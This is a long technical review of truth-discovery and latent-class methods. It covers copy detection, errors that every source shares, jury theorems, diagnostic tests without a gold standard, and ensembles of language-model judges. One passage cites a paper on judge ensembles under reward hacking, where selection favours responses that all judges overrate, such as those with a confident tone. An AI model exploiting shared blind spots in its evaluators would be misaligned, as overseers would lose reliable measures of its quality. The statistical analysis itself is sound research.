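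In *An Axiomatic Approach to Truth Discovery*, Singleton and Booth (2020) study these algorithms by stating properties that a good one should have. One property, monotonicity, requires a fact's rank to rise when another source supports it. They note that this assumes no source deserves negative trust. Monotonicity would rule out counting support from a usually wrong source as evidence against a claim, although Li and colleagues report that even very bad sources can help if an algorithm gives them negative weights. Singleton and Booth leave for future work the question of whether existing methods find the truth or only consensus.

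### Closeness to the other sources

Meir, Amir and colleagues (2023), in *Frustratingly Easy Truth Discovery*, propose a simpler way to rate sources, by measuring each one's average distance from all the others. They call their reasoning the Anna Karenina principle, after Tolstoy's line about happy and unhappy families. Good sources resemble one another because they are all close to the truth, whereas each bad source errs in its own way.

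The theorem measures distance as the squared difference between two sources' answers, averaged over questions. Let f_i be source i's expected distance from the truth, and μ the average of that quantity over the population of sources. Let b_i be the source's bias, meaning its average error on each question, and b the average bias of the population. The source's expected distance from the others, D_i, is then

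E[D_i] = f_i + μ − 2⟨b_i, b⟩,

where ⟨b_i, b⟩ multiplies the two biases question by question and averages the results. If the population's biases cancel out, the last term is zero. Each source's distance from the others is then its distance from the truth plus the same constant, μ, so ranking sources by closeness also ranks them by competence. The result requires that sources err independently given the truth, and the observed averages come close to their expected values only with enough sources and questions.

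If the biases do not cancel, closeness can distinguish only extreme cases. Meir and colleagues prove that a source whose f_i is more than nine times the average will be farther from the others than a source whose f_i is below average, and that the factor of nine cannot be reduced. Suppose the truth is 0, nearly everyone reports 1, one source reports −1 and another reports just under 3. The last two sources are almost equally far from the majority, but the first has a squared error of 1 and the second has a squared error of nearly 9.

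For yes-or-no claims, an earlier version of the work, *General-Domain Truth Discovery via Average Proximity* (2019), gives a formula that applies when each source has a single error rate f_i:

E[D_i] = μ + (1 − 2μ) f_i.

D_i is the share of claims on which source i disagrees with another source, and μ is the average error rate. If μ is 0.3, a source that errs on 10% of claims disagrees with the others 34% of the time, and one that errs on 40% disagrees 46% of the time. If μ is 0.7, more accurate sources disagree more often. A source that errs on 10% of claims disagrees 66% of the time, one that errs on 40% disagrees 54% of the time, and one that errs on 90% disagrees 34% of the time. This last rate matches that of the source that errs on 10% of claims when μ is 0.3, because the two cases are the same except that right and wrong are swapped.

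When there are more possible answers, the method can work with a less accurate crowd. The order is correct as long as μ is below 1/(1 + θ), where θ is the probability that two sources who are both wrong give the same answer. If n false answers are equally likely, θ is 1/n and the limit becomes n/(n + 1), the same as in the rule of Dong and colleagues. Both methods therefore depend on mistakes being spread across different answers.

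On real data the condition seems to hold often enough for the method to be useful. Meir and colleagues drew samples of 10 workers and 15 questions from 13 sets of multiple-choice answers. An iterative version of their method had less error than an unweighted vote on all 13 sets. The reduction ranged from 1% to 30%, measured as the difference between the two errors divided by their sum. Meir and colleagues acknowledge the obvious weakness that workers who submit similar answers, for example by colluding, increase their own weights.

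### Shared mistakes as a sign of copying

Copying creates agreement without adding evidence. Dong and colleagues illustrate this with an example in which five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 is right about all five. Sources 4 and 5 copy from source 3, but source 5 changes one entry.

| | Stonebraker | Dewitt | Bernstein | Carey | Halevy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
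| Source 1 | MIT | MSR | MSR | UCI | Google |
| Source 2 | Berkeley | MSR | MSR | AT&T | Google |
| Source 3 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 4 | MIT | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |
| Source 5 | MS | UWisc | MSR | BEA | UW |

A majority vote is wrong about Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Weighting sources by accuracy makes the results worse, because sources 3 and 4 always agree with the majority and so appear the most accurate. TruthFinder, an earlier algorithm, labels every claim from source 3 as true.

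Dong and colleagues detect copying by relying on the fact that a question has one true answer but many false ones. Two good sources working independently will often both give the true answer, but they will rarely make the same mistake. Suppose that sources err 20% of the time, each question has 100 possible false answers, and a copier copies 80% of its answers. Each true answer that two sources share then multiplies the odds that one copied the other by 1.2, each shared false answer by about 400, and each disagreement by 0.2.

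These calculations require knowing which answers are false, which is what the reader is trying to find out. The algorithm therefore alternates between estimating the probability of copying and choosing answers, giving less weight to votes that are probably copies. In the first round, before it has chosen any answers, it estimates copying from how much the sources' answers overlap. It gives each pair among sources 3, 4 and 5 a 0.99 probability of dependence, and sources 1 and 2 a 0.87 probability. With copied votes discounted, Google leads UW as Halevy's employer by 1.30 votes to 1.24. Sources 1 and 2 now appear to share only true answers, so their probability of dependence falls to 0.18, and Google's lead widens, to 1.85 votes against 1.25.

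This version gets four researchers right but still chooses BEA for Carey. A fuller version, which also estimates accuracy, switches to the correct answer, UCI, in the fourth round. Its final accuracy estimates are 0.97, 0.61, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.21, close to the true values of 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2.

The result depends on which shared answers the algorithm takes to be false. If source 3's answers were true, the table would look the same, and the algorithm would dismiss three accurate sources as copiers. A popular mistake can also conceal copying. Three shared mistakes normally multiply the odds of copying by about 64 million, but by only 1.7 if the algorithm takes them for truths. Conversely, two honest sources that share an unpopular truth look like copiers. Dong and colleagues recognise part of this problem and warn that the algorithm must consider copying from the start, because otherwise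 a much-copied source can win the first round, and its copiers then appear to share only true answers.

When most sources are reasonably good, copy detection can help a lot. Dong and colleagues tested it on 24,364 listings of computer-science books from 877 online bookshops, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A majority vote gave the correct list of authors for 71 books. Weighting sources by accuracy raised this to 79, and adding copy detection raised it to 87. In a simulation where copiers made up 80% of the sources, weighting by accuracy without copy detection did worse than a simple majority vote.

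Dong and colleagues also simulated groups of sources that try to make a false answer win against 25 ordinary sources. The algorithm withstood even 1,000 falsifiers when they copied all their answers from one another. But six were enough to falsify one answer when they copied only half of their answers and chose the rest at random, which made them look independent. Four were enough when one of them was right about everything else and the others copied 80% of their answers from it. Falsifying five answers this way took more than 700 falsifiers.

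Other records can sometimes reveal copying even when nobody knows which claims are false. Yao, Hu and colleagues use who follows whom on Twitter in *On Source Dependency Models for Reliable Social Sensing* (2016). If John follows Sally and posts that a street is congested after she has said so, they classify his claim as dependent. They then estimate separately how often each person repeats true claims and how often false ones. The network shows that John may have repeated Sally's claim, but not whether the claim is true.

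### Correlations other than copying

Sources can make the same mistakes without copying. For instance, programs that extract facts from web pages may use similar rules and misread the same sentence. Sources can also overlap less than independent sources would, as when one program reads the text of a page and another reads only its summary box. *Fusing Data with Correlations* (Pochampally, Das Sarma and colleagues, 2014) extends truth discovery to all these cases. For each group of sources, its method measures how often the whole group reports the same true claim and how often the whole group reports the same false one.

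For example, suppose half of all claims are true, and each of three sources reports 30% of true claims and 10% of false ones. If all three report a claim, the probability that it is true depends on how the sources are related.

| Relationship between the sources | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| Independent | 0.96 |
| Exact copies | 0.75 |
| Report the same true claims, but err independently | 0.997 |
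| Report the same false claims, but find true ones independently | 0.21 |

If the sources instead cover separate subjects, a claim that only one of them reports has a probability of 0.75, compared with 0.64 under independence, because the others' silence is no longer evidence against it. Dong and colleagues' copy detection handles exact copies well, but Pochampally and colleagues point out that it can mistake the other kinds of overlap for copying and cannot represent sources that complement each other.

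In one example, five programs extract facts from the Wikipedia page on Barack Obama. Four of them extract the false claim that Obama was "administered by" John G. Roberts, the judge who swore him in. If the programs were independent, the claim would have a probability of 0.62. But three of the four use similar extraction rules, and accounting for the correlations lowers the probability to 0.37.

Pochampally and colleagues estimate the correlations from training data in which they know which claims are true. This is feasible for extraction because "true" means that the page states the fact, which a person can check by reading it. Agreement rates alone would not be enough, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns sources that share only truths into sources that share only mistakes, without changing any report. Copy detection also needs evidence that the shared answers are mistakes.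 In the example of the five researchers, that evidence was a rival answer that had more independent support or came from a source that looked more accurate on the other questions. There is no rival answer when all sources make the same mistake.

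## What happens when every source shares the same error?

If every source makes the same mistakes, their reports show what the sources believe but not whether they are right. Adding more sources makes the reader more confident in the shared belief, even where it is wrong. Standard methods then overstate the sources' accuracy and assign near-certainty to some wrong answers. A reader can allow for shared error but cannot tell from the reports how large that allowance should be.

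### Why the truth drops out

Let B be 1 if the sources collectively take a claim to be true, and 0 if they take it to be false. In 1950, B was 1 for the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, although Y was 0. Each report is a noisy copy of B, since individual authors misread, misremember or dissent. We can make two assumptions:

1. Once B is fixed, the truth has no further influence on the reports.
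2. Once B is fixed, the sources report independently of one another.

Write β for P(B = 1). To find the probability of a pattern of reports x_1, …, x_n, we add up the four combinations of belief and truth:

P(x_1, …, x_n) = Σ_b Σ_y P(B = b, Y = y) · P(x_1, …, x_n | B = b).

The last factor doesn't contain y, by the first assumption. Summing over y therefore turns P(B = b, Y = y) into P(B = b), and the truth disappears. The second assumption then gives

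P(x_1, …, x_n) = β · ∏ P(x_i | B = 1) + (1 − β) · ∏ P(x_i | B = 0).

This is the Dawid–Skene formula with B in place of Y. The theorems about three or more independent sources still hold, but they now identify β and the rates at which each source reports B. The two numbers that connect belief to truth, P(Y = 1 | B = 1) and P(Y = 1 | B = 0), can each take any value from 0 to 1 without changing the probability of any report, so the base rate π can also be anything from 0 to 1.

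The same holds for each claim separately. A set of 1,000 claims has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments of truth and falsehood. If we hold the sources' beliefs fixed, their reports are equally probable under every assignment.

The first assumption alone is enough to prove the impossibility. The second explains why the failure is hard to notice. A reader with a fourth source can normally test conditional independence, but here the reports pass the test because they are independent given a hidden variable with two values, even though that variable isn't the truth.

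### A worked example

Suppose 30% of claims are true, and B is wrong on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. Each source reports B correctly 95% of the time, whether B is 1 or 0. Each source is then right about the truth with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86.

The sources believe 34% of the claims, including 27% that are true and 7% that are false. A reader who applies the three-source calculation finds that π(1 − π) is 0.2244, so the base rate appears to be 0.34 or 0.66. Assuming that sources are usually right, the reader chooses 0.34 and concludes that each source is 95% accurate. Every world in the table below produces the same reports.

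| World | Base rate π | Claims on which B is wrong | Accuracy of each source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared error | 0.34 | 0% | 95% |
| The example | 0.30 | 10% | 86% |
| Every claim is false | 0.00 | 34% | 64% |
| Belief is unrelated to truth | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| Belief is always wrong | 0.66 | 100% | 5% |

The assumption that sources are usually right excludes the fourth row and the last, which is the mirror image of the first. It does not exclude the first three rows or the continuum of worlds between them.

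More sources widen the gap between the reader's confidence and the reader's accuracy.

| Sources | Error rate the reader expects | Actual error rate | Reader's probability that a unanimously affirmed claim is false | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.7% | 10.6% | 1 in 3,500 | 20.6% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 10.1% | 1 in 1.3 million | 20.6% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 10.0% | 1 in 170 billion | 20.6% |

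With nine sources, the reader has recovered B almost perfectly and is nearly certain of the wrong answer on a tenth of the claims. Someone who knew the truth would immediately see that the sources share errors, because each source affirms 14% of false claims, but if one affirms a false claim, another does so 66% of the time. The reader can't compute the 66% figure without knowing which claims are false.

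### Juries that see the same evidence

Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem states that if jurors are independent and each is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, object that real jurors all see the same evidence, which can mislead everyone. For example, the wind might have blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene. In their model, the truth influences the evidence and the evidence influences the votes, so the evidence has the role of B.

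Dietrich and List assume that each juror is more likely than not to interpret the shared evidence as an ideal observer would. As the jury grows, the probability that the majority agrees with the ideal observer approaches 1, but the probability that the majority is right approaches only the probability that the evidence isn't misleading. Earlier models in which jurors could follow opinion leaders or schools of thought mostly predicted slower progress towards certainty, whereas in this model the limit itself is lower.

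They also calculate how far a unanimous "guilty" vote can raise the probability of guilt. Let r be the prior probability of guilt, p_1 the probability that the evidence points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and p_0 the probability that it points to innocence when the defendant is innocent. As the number of jurors grows, the probability of guilt approaches

1 / [1 + ((1 − r)/r) · ((1 − p_0)/p_1)].

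With r = 0.3 and p_1 = p_0 = 0.9, a claim that many sources unanimously affirm has a 0.794 probability of being true, the complement of the 20.6% in the table above. If conviction requires a probability of 0.95, even ten million unanimous jurors would not be enough. Once the jury is big enough, unanimity counts for no more than a large majority. In the example, the probability is 0.794 whether 95% of a thousand sources affirm the claim or all of them do.

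More jurors would help if each brought new evidence, for instance by viewing the crime scene from a different angle. The value of additional reports therefore depends on how many independent sources of evidence they draw on, and forty papers that rely on the same preparation technique may provide only one.

### How hidden classes flatter the sources

Shared error biases the estimated error rates in a predictable direction. Spencer (2008), in *When Do Latent Class Models Overstate Accuracy for Binary Classifiers*, presents a 1988 result by John Uebersax, whose proof is short. The rate at which a source affirms false claims is a weighted average:

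P(X_i = 1 | Y = 0) = P(B = 0 | Y = 0) · P(X_i = 1 | B = 0) + P(B = 1 | Y = 0) · P(X_i = 1 | B = 1).

The model's estimate of the source's false-positive rate is P(X_i = 1 | B = 0). The real rate is a weighted average of P(X_i = 1 | B = 0) and P(X_i = 1 | B = 1). If the source affirms claims it believes at least as often as claims it doesn't, the first of these is no larger than the second, so the real rate can't be lower than the estimate. In the example, the estimate is 5% and the real rate is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 14%. The same argument applies to false negatives. The argument assumes that the truth affects the reports only through B, and Spencer shows that the guarantee can fail when other characteristics of a case also affect the reports.

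One of his examples involves human assertions that researchers could check. Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau used three differently worded questions to ask 954 University of Maryland graduates about their worst grades, then compared the answers with the university's records. The table shows how many of the graduates who had received a D or an F denied it.

| Question | Denials estimated from the answers alone | Denials according to the records |
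|---|---|---|
| Did you ever receive a D or an F? | 2.1% | 26.2% |
| Did you ever receive an unsatisfactory or failing grade? | 45.1% | 59.0% |
| What was your worst grade? | 1.2% | 25.0% |

One shared error accounts for almost all of the discrepancy. If a quarter of the graduates with a D or an F answered all three questions as though they had never received one, the model's estimates would correspond to real denial rates of about 26%, 59% and 25%. Whether those graduates had forgotten the grade or preferred not to admit it, their answers were consistent, so the model counted them as accurate.

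Medical tests can fail in the same way. Spencer also reports data on three hearing tests. The model estimated their false-positive rates at 13%, 13% and 31%, but comparison with a reference test gave 40%, 36% and 54%. The model also estimated that 54% of people had impaired hearing, when 42% did. *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (Pepe and Janes, 2007) derives explicit formulas for the three-test case and concludes that the estimators "clearly have no basis" when conditional independence fails.

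### Scores instead of yes-or-no reports

The same problem arises when sources give numerical scores. AI developers often use language models as judges to score other models' answers, and they average several judges' scores in the hope that the errors will cancel. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) proves that no set of scores can reveal the part of the error that all judges share.

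They consider one prompt and a stated probability distribution over candidate responses to it. After calibration to a common scale, judge j's score for response a is

r_j(a) = q(a) + b_j + e_j(a).

Here q(a) is the response's quality, b_j is the judge's constant leniency or severity on this prompt, and e_j(a) is an error that varies between responses. Each judge's e_j averages zero over the candidates, because b_j absorbs any constant tendency. Now take any function h(a) that also averages zero over the candidates. Add it to the quality of each response and subtract it from every judge's error:

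[q(a) + h(a)] + b_j + [e_j(a) − h(a)] = r_j(a).

Every score is unchanged, and the new errors and the differences between judges still average zero. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the shared error cannot be identified from the scores and the disagreement between judges without an external anchor or further structural assumptions. The result holds regardless of the number of judges, the shape of the error distribution or how strongly the errors correlate.

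Suppose two judges score three equally likely responses.

| Response | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Quality if there is no shared error | Quality under the alternative | Shared error under the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7 | 3 | +4 |
| B | 4.0 | 6.0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| C | 3.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 7 | −4 |

Response A is the best under one account and the worst under the other. It may be good, or both judges may be rewarding a confident tone unrelated to quality. Restricting quality to "right" and "wrong" wouldn't settle this, since h could still swap equal numbers of right and wrong responses.

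Disagreement between judges can be a poor guide to the risk of error because it doesn't reflect the error they share. Suppose each judge's error is the sum of a shared part with variance C and an independent individual part with variance U. With J judges, the error of the average score has variance C + U/J. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance of the judges' scores around their average, is U(J − 1)/J. For four judges with C = 1 and U = 0.25, the error variance is 1.06 and the expected disagreement is 0.19. If instead C = 0 and U = 1, the expected disagreement is four times as large, at 0.75, but the error variance is only 0.25.

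Shared error does more harm when a system generates many responses and keeps the one with the highest average score, because this also favours responses that all the judges overrate. Averaging still removes some of the individual error. On school maths problems, where Afrin and Shihab could check the answers, selecting with five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points. They also show that random noise in an external check can't be distinguished from an error shared by all the judges, so a single imperfect check can't measure shared error unless we assume something about the check's own mistakes. Two language models they tried as checks ranked the maths answers somewhat similarly, with a correlation of 0.42, but on open-ended prompts the correlation was −0.21.

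### What a Bayesian concludes

A Bayesian reader can represent possible shared error with a prior distribution. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (Gustafson, 2020) divides the unknowns into φ, which determines the distribution of the data, and λ, which doesn't affect that distribution once φ is known. Data therefore cannot change the reader's prior distribution of λ given φ. With shared error, φ consists of β and the rates at which sources report B, and λ is how often B is wrong.

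Suppose the reader initially thinks that between 0% and 20% of shared beliefs are mistaken, with every rate in that range equally likely whatever the value of φ. After a billion reports, the reader knows β almost exactly but still considers every rate in that range equally likely. If the same rate applies to the claims that sources affirm and those they deny, a claim that all sources affirm has about a 0.9 probability of being true, and that figure comes entirely from the reader's prior.

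*Bayesian Inference in Partially Identified Models* (Gustafson, 2011) gives the general form of this limit. As data accumulate, the posterior for φ shrinks to a single point, while the posterior for λ approaches its prior given that point. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) proves a similar result for a wider class of methods. The data determine which values fit, and the prior determines how plausible each of them is.

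The usual Dawid–Skene analysis amounts to a prior that gives shared error a probability of zero, and no report can change that probability. A more cautious reader might give a probability of one half to no shared error and one half to some shared error. If the reports are equally likely under both hypotheses, both probabilities stay at one half, however many reports the reader sees.

The probability of "no shared error" can also change for reasons unrelated to shared error. Gustafson's 2020 paper gives the example of an HIV survey of 787 people, in which 699 tested negative, 52 tested positive and 36 results were missing. The survey can't show whether people with missing results were infected at the same rate as the rest. Yet in his analysis, the probability that they were rises from 0.50 to 0.79. This happens because the two hypotheses had different priors for how many results would be missing,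 and the observed 5% fitted the prior for equal infection rates better. A reader could easily mistake a similar rise in the probability of "no shared error" for evidence that the sources don't share one.

The reader can still learn something about λ indirectly from the reports if the prior links λ to φ. In the worked example, suppose the reader knows that B is wrong equally often on true and false claims. Then a β of 0.34 excludes every shared error rate between 34% and 66%, because no base rate could produce that β with such an error rate. Without the symmetry assumption, the reports exclude nothing.

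Even an uncertain assumption can be worth including. In the HIV problem with unlimited data, Gustafson compares giving the untestable assumption a probability of one half with leaving it out. Including the assumption reduces the typical error by 16% if it holds half the time, but increases the error by 12% if it never holds.

Researchers sometimes have to rely on priors of this kind. *Nested Partially-Latent Class Models for Dependent Binary Data; Estimating Disease Etiology* (Wu, Deloria-Knoll and Zeger, 2015) estimates which germs cause pneumonia in children, whose lungs doctors usually can't sample. Tests on children without pneumonia show how often each test gives a false positive. But the data do not fully determine how often a test detects a germ that is causing the disease, so Wu and colleagues asked pneumonia experts for the lowest and highest plausible rates and built their priors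 from the answers.

### What a cap on shared error guarantees

A reader who doesn't know the shared error rate can sometimes put a limit on it. *Skip sequencing* (2008), a paper on questionnaire design, gives bounds for survey answers, and the same formulas apply to B. If B is wrong on at most a share λ of all claims, the base rate must lie between β − λ and β + λ. With β = 0.34 and λ = 0.1, it lies between 0.24 and 0.44. If the 10% limit applies separately to true claims and to false ones, the base rate lies between (β − λ)/(1 − λ) and β/(1 − λ), which narrows the range to between 0.27 and 0.38. More reports cannot narrow either range.

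A loose limit on the error rate may guarantee very little. In a survey that *Skip sequencing* analyses, 7.3% of people reported needing help with bathing or showering. If up to 25% of people may have answered wrongly, the true share could be from 0% to 32.3%. If the 25% limit applies separately to those who need help and those who don't, the range is 0% to 9.7%. Both ranges include zero because every "yes" could be an error.

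The cap must also come from a suitable source. The paper cites a study that interviewed people twice and suggested an error rate of at most 17%. But a second interview doesn't expose a mistake that a person repeats, as the Maryland graduates might have.

Even a reliable cap on the number of errors in the whole set guarantees nothing about a particular claim. Suppose the sources are wrong about at most 100 of 1,000 claims. A claim drawn at random has at most a 10% chance of being an error, but a reader interested in a specific claim hasn't drawn it at random. The errors may also cluster. If 50 of the claims concern human chromosomes, the sources could be wrong about all 50. Up to 29% of the 340 claims that the sources believe could be false. For a group of 101 claims, the cap guarantees only that the sources are right about at least one, and for any smaller group it guarantees nothing.

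Limiting the error rate separately for true and false claims doesn't remove the difficulty, because the probability that an affirmed claim is true also depends on how plausible it was to begin with. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 claims are true, and the sources' shared belief, B, is wrong on 10% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. The sources then believe 9 true claims and 99 false ones. A claim that every source affirms has about an 8% chance of being true, even though B is right on 90% of all claims.

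## Can dependence between sources be modelled and removed?

A reader can correct for errors that only some sources share if at least three groups of sources err independently of one another and the reader knows which sources belong to each group. It is often possible to tell from the reports that some sources share errors, but it is much harder to tell which ones, and different groupings imply different accuracies. Methods that don't require knowing the groups rely on an assumption instead, usually that shared errors are rare or that they affect the reports less than the truth does.

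### Two tests in two populations

Medical researchers have long worked on this problem, because many diseases have no error-free test (a "gold standard") to compare other tests with. They describe a test by its sensitivity, the probability of a positive result in someone who has the disease, and its specificity, the probability of a negative result in someone who doesn't. In *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy*, Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) trace the field's standard model to Hui and Walter (1980).

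Hui and Walter's design needs only two tests, but applies them in two populations with different base rates of the disease. Two tests on one population leave five unknowns and three free frequencies. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the second population adds three free frequencies but only one unknown, its own base rate, for a total of six unknowns and six free frequencies.

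For example, suppose source 1 affirms 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, source 2 affirms 80% and 20%, and both report on two sets of claims with base rates of 0.3 and 0.6. Source 1 affirms 34% of the first set and 58% of the second, a difference of 0.24. The difference for source 2 is 0.18. Each difference equals δ_i times the gap between the base rates, so their product, 0.0432, is δ_1δ_2 times the gap squared. The covariances in the two sets, 0.1008 and 0.1152, equal δ_1δ_2 · π(1 − π). Dividing each covariance by 0.0432 cancels the δs and leaves two equations for the two base rates. The only solutions are 0.3 and 0.6, and 0.7 and 0.4 with the labels "true" and "false" swapped.

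This calculation uses all six frequencies, so no data remain to check whether the tests err independently. If they don't, the model needs two more unknowns, one for errors the tests share among people with the disease and one for errors they share among people without it. It then has eight unknowns to estimate from only six frequencies.

### Adding dependence to the model

Diagnostic tests can share errors because they have a similar biological basis, or because they all detect severe cases more easily than mild ones, as Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016) note in *The Cost of Not Having a Perfect Reference in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. Dependence can also be negative, as when two tests detect different subgroups of patients.

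The simplest correction adds a covariance c for a pair of tests:

P(x_1, x_2 | Y = 1) = P(x_1 | Y = 1) · P(x_2 | Y = 1) ± c,

with a plus sign when the two results agree and a minus sign when they differ. If two tests each have a sensitivity of 90% and err independently, both miss 1% of patients. If their results have a correlation of 0.5 among patients, c is 0.045 and both miss 5.5%.

Other models, called latent trait models, give each patient a hidden score, such as the severity of the infection, that affects the results of several tests at once. Log-linear models instead add interaction terms between pairs of tests. Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, simulated data based on real diseases, such as childhood tuberculosis, where culture, microscopy and a genetic test are all more likely to be positive when the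 child carries many bacteria. Log-linear models that included the correct pairs performed substantially better than models that assumed independence. Models that included every pair and shrank the unnecessary terms towards zero performed reasonably well when the dependence was confined to one disease class, but often failed to converge when it was more complex.

Modelling the wrong kind of dependence can be worse than modelling none. In simulations by Cerullo and colleagues, the latent trait model did acceptably on data generated from that same model, but on data with more varied correlations it sometimes did worse than a model that assumed independence. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) finds that even a mistaken assumption of independence is much better than treating one imperfect test as a gold standard, as many clinicians would.

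### What a fourth source reveals

An independence model will usually fit three yes-or-no sources whether or not it is right, because it has as many parameters as there are independent frequencies to fit. For J sources, the frequencies outnumber the parameters by 2ᴶ − 2J − 2 (Egami and Shin, 2026, *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*), which is six for four sources and 20 for five.

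With four sources, the six spare frequencies become six equations that the data must satisfy if the sources are independent. Two of them involve only covariances:

Cov(X_1, X_2) · Cov(X_3, X_4) = Cov(X_1, X_3) · Cov(X_2, X_4) = Cov(X_1, X_4) · Cov(X_2, X_3).

Each product equals [π(1 − π)]² δ_1δ_2δ_3δ_4. If sources 1 and 2 share errors, their covariance rises and the left-hand product becomes too large. The same happens if sources 3 and 4 share errors, and the other four equations do not always determine which pair shares them.

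To see why, suppose 30% of claims are true. Sources 3 and 4 each report the truth correctly 95% of the time and err independently. Sources 1 and 2 report a shared belief correctly 95% of the time, and that belief is wrong on 10% of true claims and 10% of false ones. The left-hand product is 0.031 and the other two are 0.019, so the reader can reject independence. But every report would have the same probability if the belief of sources 1 and 2 were the truth and the original truth were a mistaken belief shared by sources 3 and 4.

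| Which sources share errors | Base rate | Accuracy of sources 1 and 2 | Accuracy of sources 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.30 | 86% | 95% |
| 3 and 4 | 0.34 | 95% | 86% |

In the continuum of worlds between these, both pairs share some errors. On the tenth of claims where the two beliefs differ, no number of reports from these four sources can show which pair is right.

Because of this ambiguity, checks for dependence can point to the wrong sources. Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated about half a million datasets with four tests, in which only tests 1 and 2 shared errors, and only among people with the disease. They fitted an independence model to each dataset and compared the observed correlation between each pair of tests with the correlation the model predicted.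 The comparison found some lack of fit in 74.3% of datasets, but it pointed to tests 3 and 4, which were independent, in 64.9% and to tests 1 and 2 in only 12.1%.

In one of their settings, all four tests had a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, half the people had the disease, and the results of tests 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.5 among patients. Tests 1 and 2 agreed on 87% of people and every other pair on 82%. The fitted independence model predicted 86% for tests 1 and 2, close to the observed figure, but only 79% for tests 3 and 4. In almost every dataset, tests 3 and 4 therefore appeared to be the dependent pair. This was false, but the data could not refute it. The same results would arise if 47% of people had the disease, tests 1 and 2 erred independently with a sensitivity of 96%, and tests 3 and 4 had a specificity of 85% and tended to give false positives for the same people.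 Okkaoglu and colleagues found that the independence model's estimates were biased in these same directions.

Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence can be biased if the model assumes the wrong form of dependence between tests, and that with few tests, comparing how well the models fit may not reveal which form is right. A summary by the US National Institutes of Health calls it generally "nearly impossible" to distinguish between the competing models. According to *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, later simulations confirmed Albert and Dodd's finding, and the forms are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer.

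*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* (2013), which compares ways of reading a gene variant, argues that independence is sometimes a reasonable assumption and that researchers with more than three tests can check it by adding correlation terms. It found no convincing evidence of correlated errors in its own data. This check can detect errors shared by only some of the methods, but not a mistake common to all of them, because such a mistake leaves the fit perfect.

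### When dependence is known or rare

Dependence is easy to handle if the reader knows which sources depend on each other. Suppose sources 1 and 2 share errors, but sources 3 and 4 are independent of them and of each other. The reader can then apply the three-source formula to sources 1, 3 and 4, and again to sources 2, 3 and 4, without using the covariance between sources 1 and 2. Equivalently, the reader can treat sources 1 and 2 as one source with four possible answers.

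Weak supervision, a way to train classifiers without hand-labelled data, often relies on such knowledge. Engineers write many rough labelling rules, such as "a message that mentions a prize is spam", and combine their votes into training labels. Rules that look for similar words will make similar mistakes. In 2018, Alexander Ratner and colleagues published a method that takes the list of dependencies as input and estimates each rule's accuracy from the rest of the structure. Ariel Jaffe and colleagues had proposed a related model for machine classifiers in 2016. It places a hidden variable, like the belief shared by sources 1 and 2 above, between the truth and each group of dependent classifiers. They try to find the groups from the classifiers' covariances.

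When the dependence structure is unknown, many methods assume that it is sparse, meaning that few pairs of sources depend on each other directly. This assumption doesn't help in the four-source example, because each account involves one dependent pair. Adding a fifth source that reports the same thing as sources 3 and 4, with its own independent noise, breaks the tie. Either sources 1 and 2 share errors, which makes one dependent pair, or sources 3, 4 and 5 do, which makes three. A method that minimises the number of dependencies selects the first account and treats the larger group as more reliable. This is wrong if sources 3, 4 and 5 are the ones that share errors. Assuming sparsity is therefore similar to assuming that most sources are right, except that it concerns independence instead of accuracy.

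### Separating quality from bias in CARE

*CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to language-model judges, which may, for example, all favour long answers. It assumes that the judges' scores depend on a hidden quality factor, Q, and one or more hidden confounders, C, such as length or style.

The method starts from the precision matrix, which is the inverse of the matrix of covariances between judges. If scores follow a joint normal distribution, a zero in this matrix means that two judges' scores are unrelated once all the other variables are fixed. If we could observe Q and C and include them, the entries for pairs of judges would form a matrix S that is mostly zeros, because few judges are linked directly. Since we can't, the precision matrix of the scores alone is

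Θ = S − L,

where L reflects the hidden factors and has a rank no higher than their number. The version for two-valued quality, CARE-Tensor, has five steps:

1. Estimate Θ from the scores and split it into S and L, with a penalty for non-zero entries in S and another that keeps the rank of L low.
2. Use S to divide the judges into three groups with no strong direct links between them.
3. For every choice of one judge from each group, multiply the three scores and average the result over all items. These averages form a tensor. With one yes-or-no confounder there are four combinations of Q and C, so split the tensor into four components, each with a weight and an average score for every judge.
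4. Decide which components represent high quality. CARE finds the direction in L that accounts for the strongest shared variation, and assigns Q = 1 to the two components that score highest along it.
5. Apply Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each item is of high quality.

In a simulation with 12 judges and 10,000 items, forming the groups in step 2 from the estimated links rather than at random reduced the error in the components more than tenfold.

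If everything follows a joint normal distribution, the third moments are zero and the tensor carries no information. A second version, CARE-SVD, therefore skips steps 2 and 3 and treats the strongest direction in L as quality.

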